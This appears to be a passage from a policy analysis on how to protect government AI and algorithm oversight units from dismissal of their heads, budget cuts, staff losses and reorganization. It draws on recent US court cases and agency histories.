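A unit that only tests and reports may have a second argument. The majority accepted that some offices have no executive power, and cited an earlier case that described "investigative and informative" work as possibly only aiding Congress. This resembles part of the reasoning in *Humphrey's Executor*, which the Court left standing for agencies with no executive power. But the majority's examples of bodies that Congress created without such power include the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University, which are private organizations and so offer little support for an office inside the Commerce Department.

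Congress may therefore face a trade-off. If it lets an AI unit fine developers or issue binding rules, the unit becomes more powerful, but its head has a weaker claim to protection from dismissal. Power over the government's own software is harder to classify. The Supreme Court wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law "against private parties", and a unit that reviews a department's benefit software may not be doing that. The courts in *Slaughter* did not have to decide whether this kind of review counts as executive power.

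Congress could avoid the problem by putting the office in the legislative branch. The majority said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. GAO is one example. The president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a single 15-year term. A similar AI office could publish its findings but could not enforce anything, and it would need a legal right to executive branch records.

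None of this binds a city, a state or another country. *Slaughter* interprets the powers of the US president, while a mayor's powers come from state law and the city's charter. According to the opinion, most American states in 1787 had governors who could act only with a council's consent. A city can therefore still give the head of its algorithm office for-cause protection if state law allows it. Other countries have their own rules. European law, for example, restricts how governments dismiss some regulators.

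### Changes to civil service protection

Making the unit's head a career employee may offer some protection, because the ordinary civil service rules give most federal employees considerable security against dismissal, whatever the president thinks of their work. But the rules do not cover certain jobs of a confidential "policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character".

In 2026 the government extended that exception. Gorsuch's opinion in *Slaughter* cites a new rule covering "tens of thousands" of additional positions in both ordinary departments and independent agencies. Employees in these positions lose the usual procedural protections, so the change could affect a unit's analysts as well as its head.

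Much depends on what counts as policy work. A technician who measures error rates probably does not make policy, but a unit head who advises against a launch might. Bednar (2023), in *Bureaucratic autonomy and the policymaking capacity of United States agencies, 1998–2021*, sorted federal jobs by whether their standard descriptions mention duties such as "planning policies". In the average agency, about half the staff had such a job. This suggests how far a government could stretch the definition of a policy role, although Bednar's measure is not the legal test.

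Federal employees can challenge a dismissal before the Merit Systems Protection Board, but a federal appeals court held in December 2025 that the president could dismiss the board's members without cause. The Supreme Court declined to hear a former member's appeal on June 30, 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). A dismissed analyst may therefore have to appeal to officials whom the president can dismiss at will.

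*Slaughter* could eventually weaken civil service protection. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law scholar at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give the president direct control over nearly all federal employees. The Court did not go that far, and its older decisions still support job protection for civil servants. But a designer should not assume that a career post will remain secure for as long as the unit exists.

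### What happened when presidents ignored the limits

Several dismissals in 2025 tested these protections. The most relevant to a nested unit were those of inspectors general, who audit federal departments from the inside. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 by email without that notice. Eight sued, and in September Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful. She did not reinstate the officials, because the president could then have given notice and dismissed them again a month later.

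Advance notice of a dismissal protects the unit's head only if someone uses the time to intervene. A council that learns of a planned dismissal can hold a hearing, demand the unfinished report or threaten to cut the commissioner's budget. A well-drafted city law would keep the head in office, with full access to records, until the notice period ends, and would let the unit publish during that time. But if the council also wants the software launched, it will probably let the 30 days pass without acting.

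The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member body that reviews how federal counterterrorism programs affect privacy, had a different weakness. Its statute gives members six-year terms but does not specify when the president may dismiss them. In January 2025 the president dismissed the board's three Democratic members, leaving one member, too few for the quorum it needs to make formal decisions. In May, Judge Reggie Walton inferred that the president could dismiss members only for cause and ordered the reinstatement of the two who had sued. That summer an appeals court put the order on hold while it considered the case.

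The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules as one way for Congress to limit presidential control of commissions. The Senate could refuse to confirm the president's nominees, leaving a commission with too few members to act. This may work for a regulator whose powers the president wants to use, but it works badly for a watchdog, because a president who dislikes its reports may be happy to see it unable to act. A board that oversees AI should be able to publish finished work even when most of its seats are empty.

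A fixed term does little to protect a unit's head if the president can end it early. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is part of the Labor Department, has a four-year term of this kind. On August 1, 2025, the bureau reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for the previous two months by 258,000. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. The dismissal came too late to suppress the report, but it could make staff more cautious about later ones.

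Shira Perlmutter was the Register of Copyrights, who is appointed by the Librarian of Congress rather than the president. In May 2025 the White House dismissed her a day after her office released a draft report on when AI developers may train their models on copyrighted work. She sued, and a court let her return to work while the case continued. Executive Functions' *SCOTUS Interim Orders on Executive Action (2025)*, a tracker of Supreme Court cases, records that the government asked the justices to suspend that order and that they put off a decision until *Slaughter* and *Cook* were decided. They then refused the request, though the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not rule on whether the dismissal was lawful. For now, the case offers some support for giving the power of appointment to someone other than the president.

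Court orders often come too late to help. Lower courts reinstated Slaughter and a member of the National Labor Relations Board, but the Supreme Court suspended those orders within months. As Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports, the president left the FTC's Democratic seats empty. A unit may need its independence for only the few weeks around one launch, and a lawsuit can easily take longer.

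These cases all come from one administration, which believed that many of the legal limits were unconstitutional. They are better evidence about a determined president than about an ordinary commissioner, who may lack good lawyers or prefer to avoid a public fight. They also leave out superiors who considered a dismissal, read the law and gave up. Gorsuch mentions that the law does not explicitly protect members of the Securities and Exchange Commission from dismissal, yet for decades officials generally behaved as if it did. Such a custom can protect people well for a long time, but they cannot enforce it if a president decides to ignore it.

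### Whether insulation produces a more expert agency

Supporters of insulation also expect it to attract and keep skilled people. This matters for AI testing, because an experienced evaluator can often earn far more at a company. But two studies of US agencies reached different conclusions.

Neal Devins and David Lewis (2023) used a survey that asked federal executives how skilled various agencies' workforces were. As Bednar reports, they found no statistically distinguishable difference between independent commissions and other agencies. They concluded that independent agencies are "not particularly expert, influential or independent". Failing to detect a difference does not prove that none exists, especially if the estimates are imprecise. The survey measures agencies' reputations, so an executive's answer may reflect political sympathies, a recent scandal or an old rivalry with the agency.

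Bednar used personnel files instead. The data cover 261 agencies from 1998 to 2021 and contain more than 190 million records, each describing one employee in one year. Bednar selected the employees whose jobs involve making policy and calculated five figures for each agency every year:

- the share of these employees with a college education, which averaged 74 percent
- their length of government service, which averaged 15.6 years
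- their average salary, about $116,000 in 2020 dollars
- their share of the agency's whole workforce
- their number, on a logarithmic scale

A statistical model combined the five figures into a single score for policymaking capacity, the ability to produce rules and other policies. Bednar checked the scores against how long agencies took to finish major regulations. At any given moment, an agency one standard deviation above average was about 12 percent more likely to finish a pending rule than an average agency.

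To measure independence, Bednar used two scales by the political scientist Jennifer Selin. One reflects the president's influence over choosing and dismissing an agency's leaders, and the other reflects the White House's power to review the agency's policies. An increase of one standard deviation on either scale went with an increase in capacity of more than a quarter of a standard deviation. If capacity scores follow a bell curve, that is roughly the gap between the middle of the ranking and the 60th percentile. The difference was larger when Bednar compared independent commissions with all other agencies.

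This is a meaningful difference, but insulation may not have caused it. Congress may give more independence to agencies that need experts anyway, such as those overseeing nuclear plants or financial markets. Bednar partly addressed this by comparing agencies in the same policy area and adjusting for their age, their political leaning and the year. But two agencies in the same area, such as energy, may still have very different jobs. The study also does not track what happens when an agency gains or loses protection.

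The components of the score may also favor commissions. Some independent financial regulators can pay more than ordinary departments, and higher pay raises the score directly. A small commission that mostly writes rules will also have a larger share of policy staff than a department that runs prisons or guards borders. Bednar reports similar results with other versions of the measure, which weakens these objections but does not remove them. Agencies can also score high without independence, as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy Department do.

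The two studies also measure different things. Personnel files capture education and experience well, but the survey may be better at detecting good management and teamwork. Bednar's result is more relevant to recruitment, and it moderately supports the idea that insulated agencies can more easily attract and keep qualified people. For an AI unit, the benefit would probably be smaller if only the head had protection and the commissioner still controlled everyone else's pay and promotion.

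Neither study measures candor, and pay, expertise and length of service don't determine whether someone will soften a finding. The better reason to protect the unit's head is therefore the one the Court gave in 1935, that people are less likely to defy someone who can dismiss them at will.

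## Securing the unit's money and staff

A commissioner who cannot dismiss the head of the algorithm office can still cut the office's budget so that it has no staff to run the tests. A budget cut is harder to challenge than a dismissal because money is usually short.

### From a budget request to a filled post

Suppose the head of the oversight unit wants four more testers. The request goes to the commissioner, who compares it with everything else the department wants, including new software, and can drop it without telling anyone. If the commissioner keeps it, the central budget office reviews it and can also cut it. In a city, the budget office works for the mayor, and in the federal government it is the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The legislature usually sees only the final figure.

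Legislators vote in public, but they often approve one sum for a whole department. A cut to a small unit is then hard to see in the much larger total, and the commissioner may be able to spend the unit's share on something else. Even after the vote, the unit may have to wait for its money, because OMB apportions most federal funds, releasing them in stages or for particular purposes. Someone must then approve each hire. A personnel office can spend months on a job description, and outsiders will see that the post is vacant but not why.

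In *The President's Budget as a Source of Agency Policy Control*, the legal scholar Eloise Pasachoff identifies seven "levers" that OMB's budget and management work gives the White House over agencies. One is secrecy. Officials are not allowed to discuss the requests that OMB turned down (Pasachoff 2018), so Congress may never learn that a unit asked for ten testers and got six. OMB's budget examiners are highly qualified but often fairly junior (Pasachoff 2017). An examiner might cut an AI testing unit without meaning to silence it, because nobody has explained what the tests are for.

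Publishing apportionment and transfer decisions would make unexplained cuts easier to notice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* lists the transparency of OMB's apportionments, and agencies' transfers of money between accounts, among the topics Congress may want to examine.

### What each safeguard costs

Lawmakers can protect a unit's money at several of these stages, but every method has a price.

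| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A separate budget line | Hiding a cut in the department's total, or spending the unit's money elsewhere | Less flexibility, and an easy target for hostile legislators |
| A request that reaches the legislature unaltered | Cutting the request in private | Nobody has weighed it against other needs, and the unit may ask for too much |
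| A fee or levy on industry | Cutting the unit to save taxpayers' money | Less control by elected officials, and more exposure to the companies that pay |
| Multi-year funding | Letting the money lapse at the end of the year | Fewer regular occasions for legislators to question the unit |
| A minimum number of posts | Shrinking the unit gradually | Staff the unit may not need, and a minimum that can become a maximum |

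The drawback of sending the council an unaltered budget request is fairly easy to reduce. The mayor can recommend a lower figure, as long as the council also receives the original.

The Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* (2023) compares eight agencies that use several of these methods. OMB does not review the agencies' budget requests, and six of the eight set their own budgets. Congress sets the budgets of the other two, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Congressional Research Service thinks the CFTC may face slightly more pressure on its budget because it depends on general government revenue, so legislators can give any money they cut from it to another agency. The SEC collects fees to match whatever budget Congress sets, so cutting its budget frees no money for other agencies.

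If a levy takes an agency's funding out of elected officials' control, the companies the agency regulates may gain influence over it. This risk could be serious for an AI institute, because a few large developers would pay most of the levy and the institute might need their permission to test their models. Charging per test would be worse, since a company could avoid the bill by refusing to take part. A law could instead charge every developer above a certain size, whether or not it submits a model for testing.

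A city that reviews its own software has no obvious industry to charge. It could fund its algorithm office with a small percentage of each AI contract, but the office would then earn more whenever the city bought more AI, which would give it its own reason to favor deployment.

### A levy that did not protect its unit

The Treasury Department's Office of Financial Research is a useful test of these safeguards. Congress created it in 2010 as a nested unit that studies and reports on risks to the financial system, to give warning of them. Its protections looked strong. Under the U.S. Code's *Office of Financial Research established*, a director with a six-year term sets the office's budget and staff numbers, and nobody may require the director to have testimony to Congress approved in advance. A levy on the largest financial companies funds the office. Under the U.S. Code's *12 U.S.C. § 5345*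 (2021), the money goes into a separate fund, stays available until spent and does not need OMB's apportionment.

But the director must set the budget and staff numbers "in consultation with" the Treasury Secretary, who chairs a council of financial regulators. The Secretary also sets the levy's rates, with the council's approval. The director does not need the Secretary's consent on the budget or staff numbers, so a determined director might have resisted a cut. However, the law does not list grounds for dismissing the director.

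In 2017 a Treasury Department budget summary, *Office of Financial Research*, set out a plan to cut the office from 223 posts to 139 and its budget from $101.4 million to $76.1 million. The stated reason was government efficiency, although companies funded the office, so taxpayers would save nothing. That December the director, Richard Berner (2017), told Congress in *Examining the Office of Financial Research* that the office had 207 staff, who had just heard that cuts would follow the president's budget.

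Berner was already leaving, about a year before his term ended. According to American Banker's *Pink slips coming for big chunk of Dodd-Frank agency staff*, the Treasury's chief risk officer, Ken Phelan, became acting director and kept his existing job. Phelan now had authority over the office's budget while serving as a senior Treasury employee, which made the duty to consult the Secretary a poor check on the Treasury. GARP, a professional association for risk managers, reports in *Ken Phelan Steps Down as US Treasury Chief Risk Officer* that the workforce fell from 210 to 152 during fiscal year 2018 and that the office cut another 40 positions soon afterward.

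No public evidence links these cuts to a particular finding, and the office had problems of its own. In a staff survey, 38.9 percent said it was successful at its mission, compared with 72 percent across the Treasury. Consultants who studied the office partly blamed weak political support. One policy analyst told American Banker that the consumer finance bureau "has a patron" in Congress while this office "is an orphan". Whatever its motive, the department could shrink the office by nearly half without a new law.

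The office lost staff again after it had recovered. GARP (2026) reports that the office had 205 employees in January 2025 and 109 at the end of the fiscal year, after many accepted offers to resign. The Treasury Department then planned for 72 posts and a budget of $85.5 million in fiscal year 2026. In March 2026 managers announced layoffs that would leave about 70 people. Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026) reports that managers told staff the Treasury's decision to shrink the budget had made the layoffs necessary. Republicans in Congress had tried to abolish the office in 2025, but the Senate's rules adviser found that their bill could not include the change, so the office kept its legal existence even as it lost most of its staff.

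A levy determines who pays for a unit, but someone still has to decide how much to collect and spend. The law governing an AI unit could let its head set the budget, up to a fixed limit, without consulting the department. The law should also specify who takes over when the head leaves, preferably the unit's senior deputy, and bar anyone with another job in the department from taking over.

### Money that needs someone's permission

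The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight regulated the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from inside the housing department. The two companies paid for the office, but the Congressional Research Service notes that this income was "subject to appropriation by Congress". The office therefore could not bill Fannie Mae more for a longer investigation without Congress's approval.

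This mattered in 2004, when the regulator was conducting a special examination of Fannie Mae's accounts. Inman's *Congressmen ask more funds Fannie regulator* (2004) reports that two senior members of the House asked for $59.2 million for the regulator for the following year, up from $39.9 million. Their letter shows a benefit of annual votes, since legislators can publicly defend a watchdog as well as cut its budget. But a company under examination can also lobby those legislators. Several reform bills would have freed the levy from annual approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improving the Effectiveness of GSE Oversight*. The agency that replaced the regulator in 2008 does not need that approval. Under the U.S. Code's *12 USC 4516*, its director sets the levy and can keep a reserve.

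Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau even more freedom. Each quarter the bureau's director asks the Federal Reserve for the amount the director considers necessary, up to a legal limit, and the Federal Reserve must pay. This protects the bureau from an annual vote, but it works only if the director asks for the money. In 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, who also ran OMB, refused to do so.

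The dispute was about a law that lets the bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". In November 2025 the Justice Department interpreted that phrase to mean profits, and the Federal Reserve was making none. Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected this interpretation on December 30, calling it "flawed reasoning", as Banking Dive reports. She held that earnings meant everything the Federal Reserve takes in. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) argues that her interpretation conflicts with the law's text and history and creates a constitutional problem, because the Constitution requires Congress to control spending.

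Vought complied in January 2026 and asked for $145 million for the quarter. By then Congress had also lowered the bureau's annual funding limit to $445 million, from $785.4 million in 2024, according to American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding* (2026). A federal judge in California ruled in March that the refusal to request money had been unlawful. On September 28 a federal court in Oregon agreed and held that Vought's successor must request the necessary funds. The Office of the Attorney General of Maryland's *Attorney General Brown Announces Win in CFPB Funding Lawsuit* notes that an appeal could still change the result.

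Protecting the bureau's staff took a separate court fight. In June 2026 an appeals court blocked a plan to immediately cut about two-thirds of the workforce, as Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) reports. The bureau's funding law helped because it gave judges a clear duty to enforce. But the bureau also had 22 state attorneys general and a staff union to sue on its behalf, and a small AI unit might have neither.

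OMB can also withhold money that an agency already has. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency trains federal inspectors general and runs websites and complaint hotlines for them. Unspent money in its account does not expire. In September 2025, OMB refused to apportion the council's funds for the coming year "despite funds currently being available", the council's acting chair wrote to lawmakers in a letter quoted in Agri-Pulse's *Federal inspector general websites go dark as watchdog agency loses funds*.

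The damage spread because 28 inspectors general depended on the council's technical services, according to a letter from House Democrats Garcia and Raskin (2025). At least 15 oversight websites went offline. OMB told MeriTalk that inspectors general had become "corrupt" and "partisan" (*Trump Administration Halts Funding for Federal Watchdog Council*). Two senior Republican senators, Collins and Grassley (2025), asked OMB to reverse its decision. MeriTalk later reported that OMB released $4.3 million in November, enough to last until January 30.

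Multi-year funding therefore needs an exemption from apportionment, which the Office of Financial Research has and the council lacked. A city could go further and order its finance office to pay a fixed sum into the algorithm office's account on a set date, without waiting for a request. The city council would then have to vote again to stop paying a badly run office. The unit should also have its own website and servers where it can afford them, because a department that hosts its reports can take them offline.

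### What the AI units can afford

The US federal testing center has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). That puts the British budget at roughly $80 million. The British institute is also government-funded, so its larger budget is better evidence of how much it can test than of how independent it is.

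OpenAI, whose models the center might test, has urged policymakers to increase the center's funding. This may be good advice, but relying on OpenAI's lobbying would give the company more leverage over the center.

New York City's 2026 budget includes $1.4 million for six employees at a new algorithm office, as City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* reports. That is about $233,000 per employee. At that rate, the federal center's entire budget would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

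City agencies reported 86 algorithmic tools for 2025, up from 55 a year earlier and 31 in 2022, according to the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). If the city office oversaw all of them, six employees would have about 14 tools each. But some employees must also handle public complaints, set citywide standards, and run the office. If two people do that work, the other four would have 21 or 22 tools each.

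The table is based on each reviewer working 220 days a year and a full audit, with access to case records and a proper test of error rates, taking two people four months. Both figures are rough guesses, and a designer should replace them with local ones.

| How the office uses its staff | Tools it covers in a year | Reviewer-days per tool |
|---|---|---|
| All six employees review tools | 86 | 15 |
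| Four employees review tools | 86 | 10 |
| Four reviewers, after another 56 percent rise in tools | 134 | 7 |
| Four reviewers, full audits only | 6 | 147 |
| Four reviewers, a two-day check of every tool and full audits with the remaining time | 86 checked, nearly 5 audited | 2 for a check, 147 for an audit |

In ten days, a reviewer could probably read a tool's documentation, interview its operators and examine any tests the agency has run. That would catch an untested tool, but probably not fraud software that flags too many honest claimants, because the reviewer would need to obtain past cases and check what happened to them. Full audits could find this problem, but at six a year the office would need about 14 years to reach every tool. Auditing each tool every three years would take about 19 reviewers and cost roughly $4.5 million a year at the city's rate per post.

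The real caseload may be larger. The city counts a tool only if it uses AI or similar data analysis, helps make or carry out policy decisions, and materially affects the public. Agencies decide what to report, and 39 of the 58 that took part reported no tools. The technology office, which promotes technology, reported eight tools and the Mayor's Office reported 12, together nearly a quarter of the list.

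With so few staff, the choice of which tools to audit matters as much as the quality of each audit. The quality assurance unit at the city's child welfare agency can review only about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, so it uses a predictive model to select the cases with the highest risk of severe harm. An algorithm office could similarly rank tools by possible harm. But if the commissioner controls the ranking, the fraud software may never reach the top. The head of the office should choose which tools to audit and publish the list, including the tools that the office had no time to audit.

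By July 2026 there was no sign that the city's new office existed, although the law required it by June and the budget had money for its staff. The reason is unclear, and recruiting for a new office can easily take longer than planned. Even so, a legal minimum for staffing should count filled posts rather than budgeted ones. The 2025 staff cuts at the Pentagon's test office show that even a long-established office can need such a minimum.

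The city could also tie the minimum number of reviewers to the caseload, for example by requiring one for every ten reported tools, which would currently mean nine. Someone other than the technology department would then have to count the tools, since the department could keep the unit small by reporting fewer of them.

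## Protecting the unit from being renamed, merged or closed

Under President Dwight Eisenhower, Agriculture Secretary Ezra Taft Benson closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics and gave its work to two other parts of the department. The bureau had angered members of Congress with an unwelcome forecast of cotton prices, and Southern conservatives with a community survey in Mississippi that touched on race. Lewis (2002) cites the bureau in *The Politics of Agency Termination* as an example of opponents destroying an office when they get the chance.

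A commissioner could merge the algorithm office with the division that buys software. The office's head would still have a job and its staff would still have salaries, so the protections against dismissal and budget cuts might never apply.

### Who can undo each legal basis

The unit's legal basis determines whose agreement a superior needs before reorganizing it. The table begins with the weakest.

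| Legal basis | Who can undo it | What the department head can usually still change alone |
|---|---|---|
| Department head's memo | The department head or any successor | Everything, including whether the unit exists |
| Executive order | The president or mayor, or a successor | Staffing, location and anything else the order leaves open |
| Appropriations clause | The legislature, which can also let it lapse | Name, mission, reporting line and location, unless the clause covers them |
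| Statute | The legislature, normally with the president's or mayor's signature | Whatever the statute leaves open, often staffing, location and internal reporting lines |
| City charter | The voters or the council, depending on state law and the subject | The same as under a statute |

Many federal offices exist only because a department head decided to create them. Department heads do this by combining their power to delegate work with a "housekeeping statute" that lets them make rules for running their departments. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) gives the example of the Office of Human Development Services, which the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare set up in 1977. The head of GAO later confirmed that these powers were enough to create it. A later secretary can normally use the same powers to close such an office.

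An executive order protects the unit from the department head but not from the next president or mayor. New York City created its first algorithms officer post by executive order and lost it under the next mayor.

Legislators can protect a unit by giving it money for a particular duty, which the executive branch generally may not move to another office without their permission. But this protection usually lasts only as long as the budget, and legislators can also close a unit by ending its funding, even if a statute created it. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment this way in 1995 and never repealed the law that created it. *Policy networks and the US congressional efforts* (2012) compares that office with three other agencies that Congress tried to eliminate. Only the National Endowment for the Arts survived, which the article attributes to its active network of outside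 supporters.

The protection a statute gives depends on its wording. Congress often assigns a duty to the head of a department, who can pass it to any office and later take it back. A law that tells the Commerce Secretary to test AI models does little to protect the unit that currently runs the tests. Courts are stricter when Congress specifies who must do the work. One law let the Attorney General, or an assistant attorney general chosen by the Attorney General, approve requests to a judge for wiretaps. When an executive assistant approved a request instead, the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors could not use the evidence.

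A city's charter, its basic law, is sometimes no harder to change than an ordinary law. New York's city council, for example, can amend much of the city's charter without a referendum. A designer should check whether the algorithm office falls under one of the subjects that do require one.

### How long agencies last

The sample in political scientist Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study of federal agencies favored survivors, because his method missed any agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Kaufman reported that only 27 of 421 agencies had closed, which fit the long-held belief among scholars that government agencies almost never die.

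Lewis corrected for this with a list of 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997. The list came from the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory that also includes closed agencies. By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 (59 percent) had ended. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59 percent, but Lewis's article gives 62 percent.

A simple percentage treats an agency created in 1996 like one created in 1946, even though the newer agency has had little time to fail. Survival analysis avoids this problem by estimating the hazard rate, which is the probability that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. An agency still open in 1997 counts as a survivor for every year up to that point, and the researcher does not have to guess when it will close.

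Lewis had 6,550 observations, each covering one agency in one year, and 251 closures, so about 4 in every 100 agencies closed in an average year. Lewis estimated how different conditions changed this risk, adjusting for unemployment, war and whether Congress or the president had meant the agency to be temporary. In any given year, an agency created by statute was about half as likely to close as one the executive branch had created on its own.

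A difference in yearly risk adds up over time. If offices with a statute had a 3 percent chance of closing each year and offices without one had a 6 percent chance, 74 percent of the first group would still exist after ten years, compared with 54 percent of the second. These rates are invented, but their ratio is close to the one Lewis found.

The risk also rose by about 67 percent when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. It was about twice as high when one party controlled both the White House and Congress as when control was divided. A separate budget line, which Lewis used as a measure of an agency's size, made no clear difference. Such a line may make it harder to cut the unit's money secretly, but Lewis's results give little evidence that it keeps the unit open.

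*Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis, 2002) studied 425 agencies from nearly the same period and found that presidents and their appointees had created more than half of them without new legislation.

| How the agency began | Number of agencies | Average years it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 180 | 17.6 |
| Executive order | 43 | 8.8 |
| Department head's order | 172 | 12.1 |
| Reorganization plan that a president sent to Congress | 30 | 18.6 |

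These averages are less reliable than Lewis's estimates because they include agencies that were still open, whose final ages nobody knew. Even so, agencies created by department heads surprisingly lasted longer on average than those created by presidents. Nearly half of the agencies that began with an executive order were in the Executive Office of the President, where a new president may be quickest to make changes. An obscure office deep inside a department may escape notice for longer.

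The legal basis also affects the other protections a unit can have. None of the agencies that began with an executive order or a department head's order had fixed terms for their political appointees, while about a third of those with a statute did.

An executive order can still be a useful start. President John F. Kennedy created the Peace Corps by executive order after Republicans rejected the idea. By the time Congress considered putting it into law, the Peace Corps had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries, so closing it would have been difficult. A mayor could likewise open an algorithm office by order and ask the council for a law once residents began to use it.

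Neither study proves that a statute causes an agency to last longer. Congress may write statutes mainly for agencies that already have broad support, and those would probably last longer anyway. Lewis left out advisory bodies, research institutions, inspectors general and offices too small to be listed in the government directory, and an AI oversight unit could easily be one of these. The data are also almost thirty years old.

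Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government eliminated it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A change of name alone did not count, and neither did a loss of staff. The Office of Financial Research would count as a survivor, even though it has lost about two-thirds of its workforce since January 2025.

In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis argue that politicians cannot easily reverse the closure of an agency and that a replacement is expensive. If so, a superior who distrusts a unit may prefer to keep it open but make it ineffective. The survival studies would count such a unit as having survived.

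### US reorganization law after 2025

Between 1932 and 1984, Congress repeatedly let US presidents reorganize the government by submitting plans, without an ordinary law. Under most versions of this authority, a plan took effect unless Congress rejected it, and from 1949 either chamber could do so alone. Presidents submitted more than 100 plans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025), and used them to create the Environmental Protection Agency and other agencies.

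In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not block executive action in this way without passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Congress then changed the procedure so that a plan took effect only if both chambers approved it and the president signed the approval. No president used the new procedure before it expired at the end of 1984.

Several presidents have since asked Congress to revive the power. The latest attempt, the *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025*, was ready for debate by the full House in January 2026. As introduced, the bill would have restored the power only through 2026 but widened its scope, letting a president propose abolishing whole departments, independent regulators and programs that statutes require.

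Both chambers would still have to approve each plan. But Senator Lee's office, which promoted the bill, argued that reorganization plans "circumvent the filibuster", the Senate practice that lets a minority block most bills unless 60 senators vote to proceed. Under a law like this, a statute could therefore protect an AI unit much less effectively.

Without this power, the president has relied on staff cuts and on agencies' existing authority to organize themselves. In February 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to prepare for large layoffs. According to the Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, the White House then told each agency to submit a plan for layoffs and reorganization. Unions, nonprofit groups and local governments sued, and a judge in California blocked the effort in May.

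On July 8, 2025, in *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees*, the Supreme Court suspended the judge's order while the case continued. The justices thought the government would probably succeed in showing that the president's general instruction was lawful, but they expressed "no view on the legality" of any particular agency's plan (quoted in the National Law Review). Justice Sotomayor agreed with the decision, and only Justice Jackson dissented, according to SCOTUSblog.

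Six days later, in *McMahon v. New York* (2025), the Supreme Court suspended another order, which had required the Education Department to take back as many as 1,400 workers. A lower court had found that the department could not perform its legal duties without them. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Lets Trump Continue Education Department Layoffs* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court gave no reasons. Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the decision gave the president "the power to repeal statutes" by dismissing the people who carry them out.

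Both orders were temporary, and neither settled whether the layoffs were legal, but employees lost their jobs while the lawsuits continued.

In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit threw out the California judge's order but allowed the plaintiffs to keep seeking the agencies' plans, which the government had refused to produce. In January 2026 the court declined to rehear the case, according to Thomson Reuters' *9th Circuit Denies Rehearing in Trump Mass Layoff Suit*. If such plans stay secret, a unit may first learn that its department intends to close it when the layoff notices arrive.

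Judges have been more willing to protect duties that Congress has spelled out. A court in Rhode Island blocked layoffs at the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, which helps settle labor disputes. Just Security's *Federal Court Halts Mass Layoffs Civil Service* reports that the judge thought the government had probably acted unlawfully by eliminating the service's core programs when Congress had not repealed or defunded them. A court used similar reasoning in 1973 when it stopped the Nixon administration from dismantling the Office of Economic Opportunity, an antipoverty agency that Congress had created.

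The dispute over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows how uncertain this protection is. In August 2025 an appeals panel ruled two to one for the bureau's acting director, who claimed authority to dismiss up to 90 percent of its staff. The full court later set that ruling aside (American Banker, *Appeals court agrees to rehear CFPB union's case*). In June 2026 it blocked the immediate cuts but sent the case back to Judge Jackson, who must decide whether to keep, change or end her order forbidding layoffs that would prevent the bureau from performing its legal duties (Consumer Finance Monitor, *D.C. Circuit sends CFPB restructuring dispute back to district court*, 2026). Such an order would protect an AI unit less if the unit's only legal duty were to "advise" the department, since two people could plausibly do that.

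A department can also move an office so far away that its staff resign. In July 2026, unions sued to stop an Agriculture Department reorganization that required employees to report to new locations across the country by the fall. They argued that the moves were really layoffs (Newhouse, 2026, *Unions sue to block USDA reorganization, arguing it’s a RIF in disguise*). The department may have good reasons to move people, but an experienced AI tester who can easily find another job nearby is especially likely to leave.

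### What survived at the Homeland Security Department

Two sets of closures in 2025 allow a rough comparison of how well an executive order and a statute protect a unit. In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of the first body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members came from government and industry. It investigated major hacks much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. In 2024 it published a report severely criticizing Microsoft's security. By January 2025 it was investigating how Chinese hackers had entered American telephone networks.

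In a memo that month, the acting Homeland Security secretary ended the membership of everyone on the department's advisory committees, citing a need to eliminate the misuse of resources. This left the board with no one to continue the investigation. The dismissals did not require revoking Biden's order, because it called for a board but did not protect its members. The department said former members could reapply, but it did not appoint a new board in the following months. Because the memo applied to every advisory committee, it is weak evidence that the department wanted to stop this investigation.

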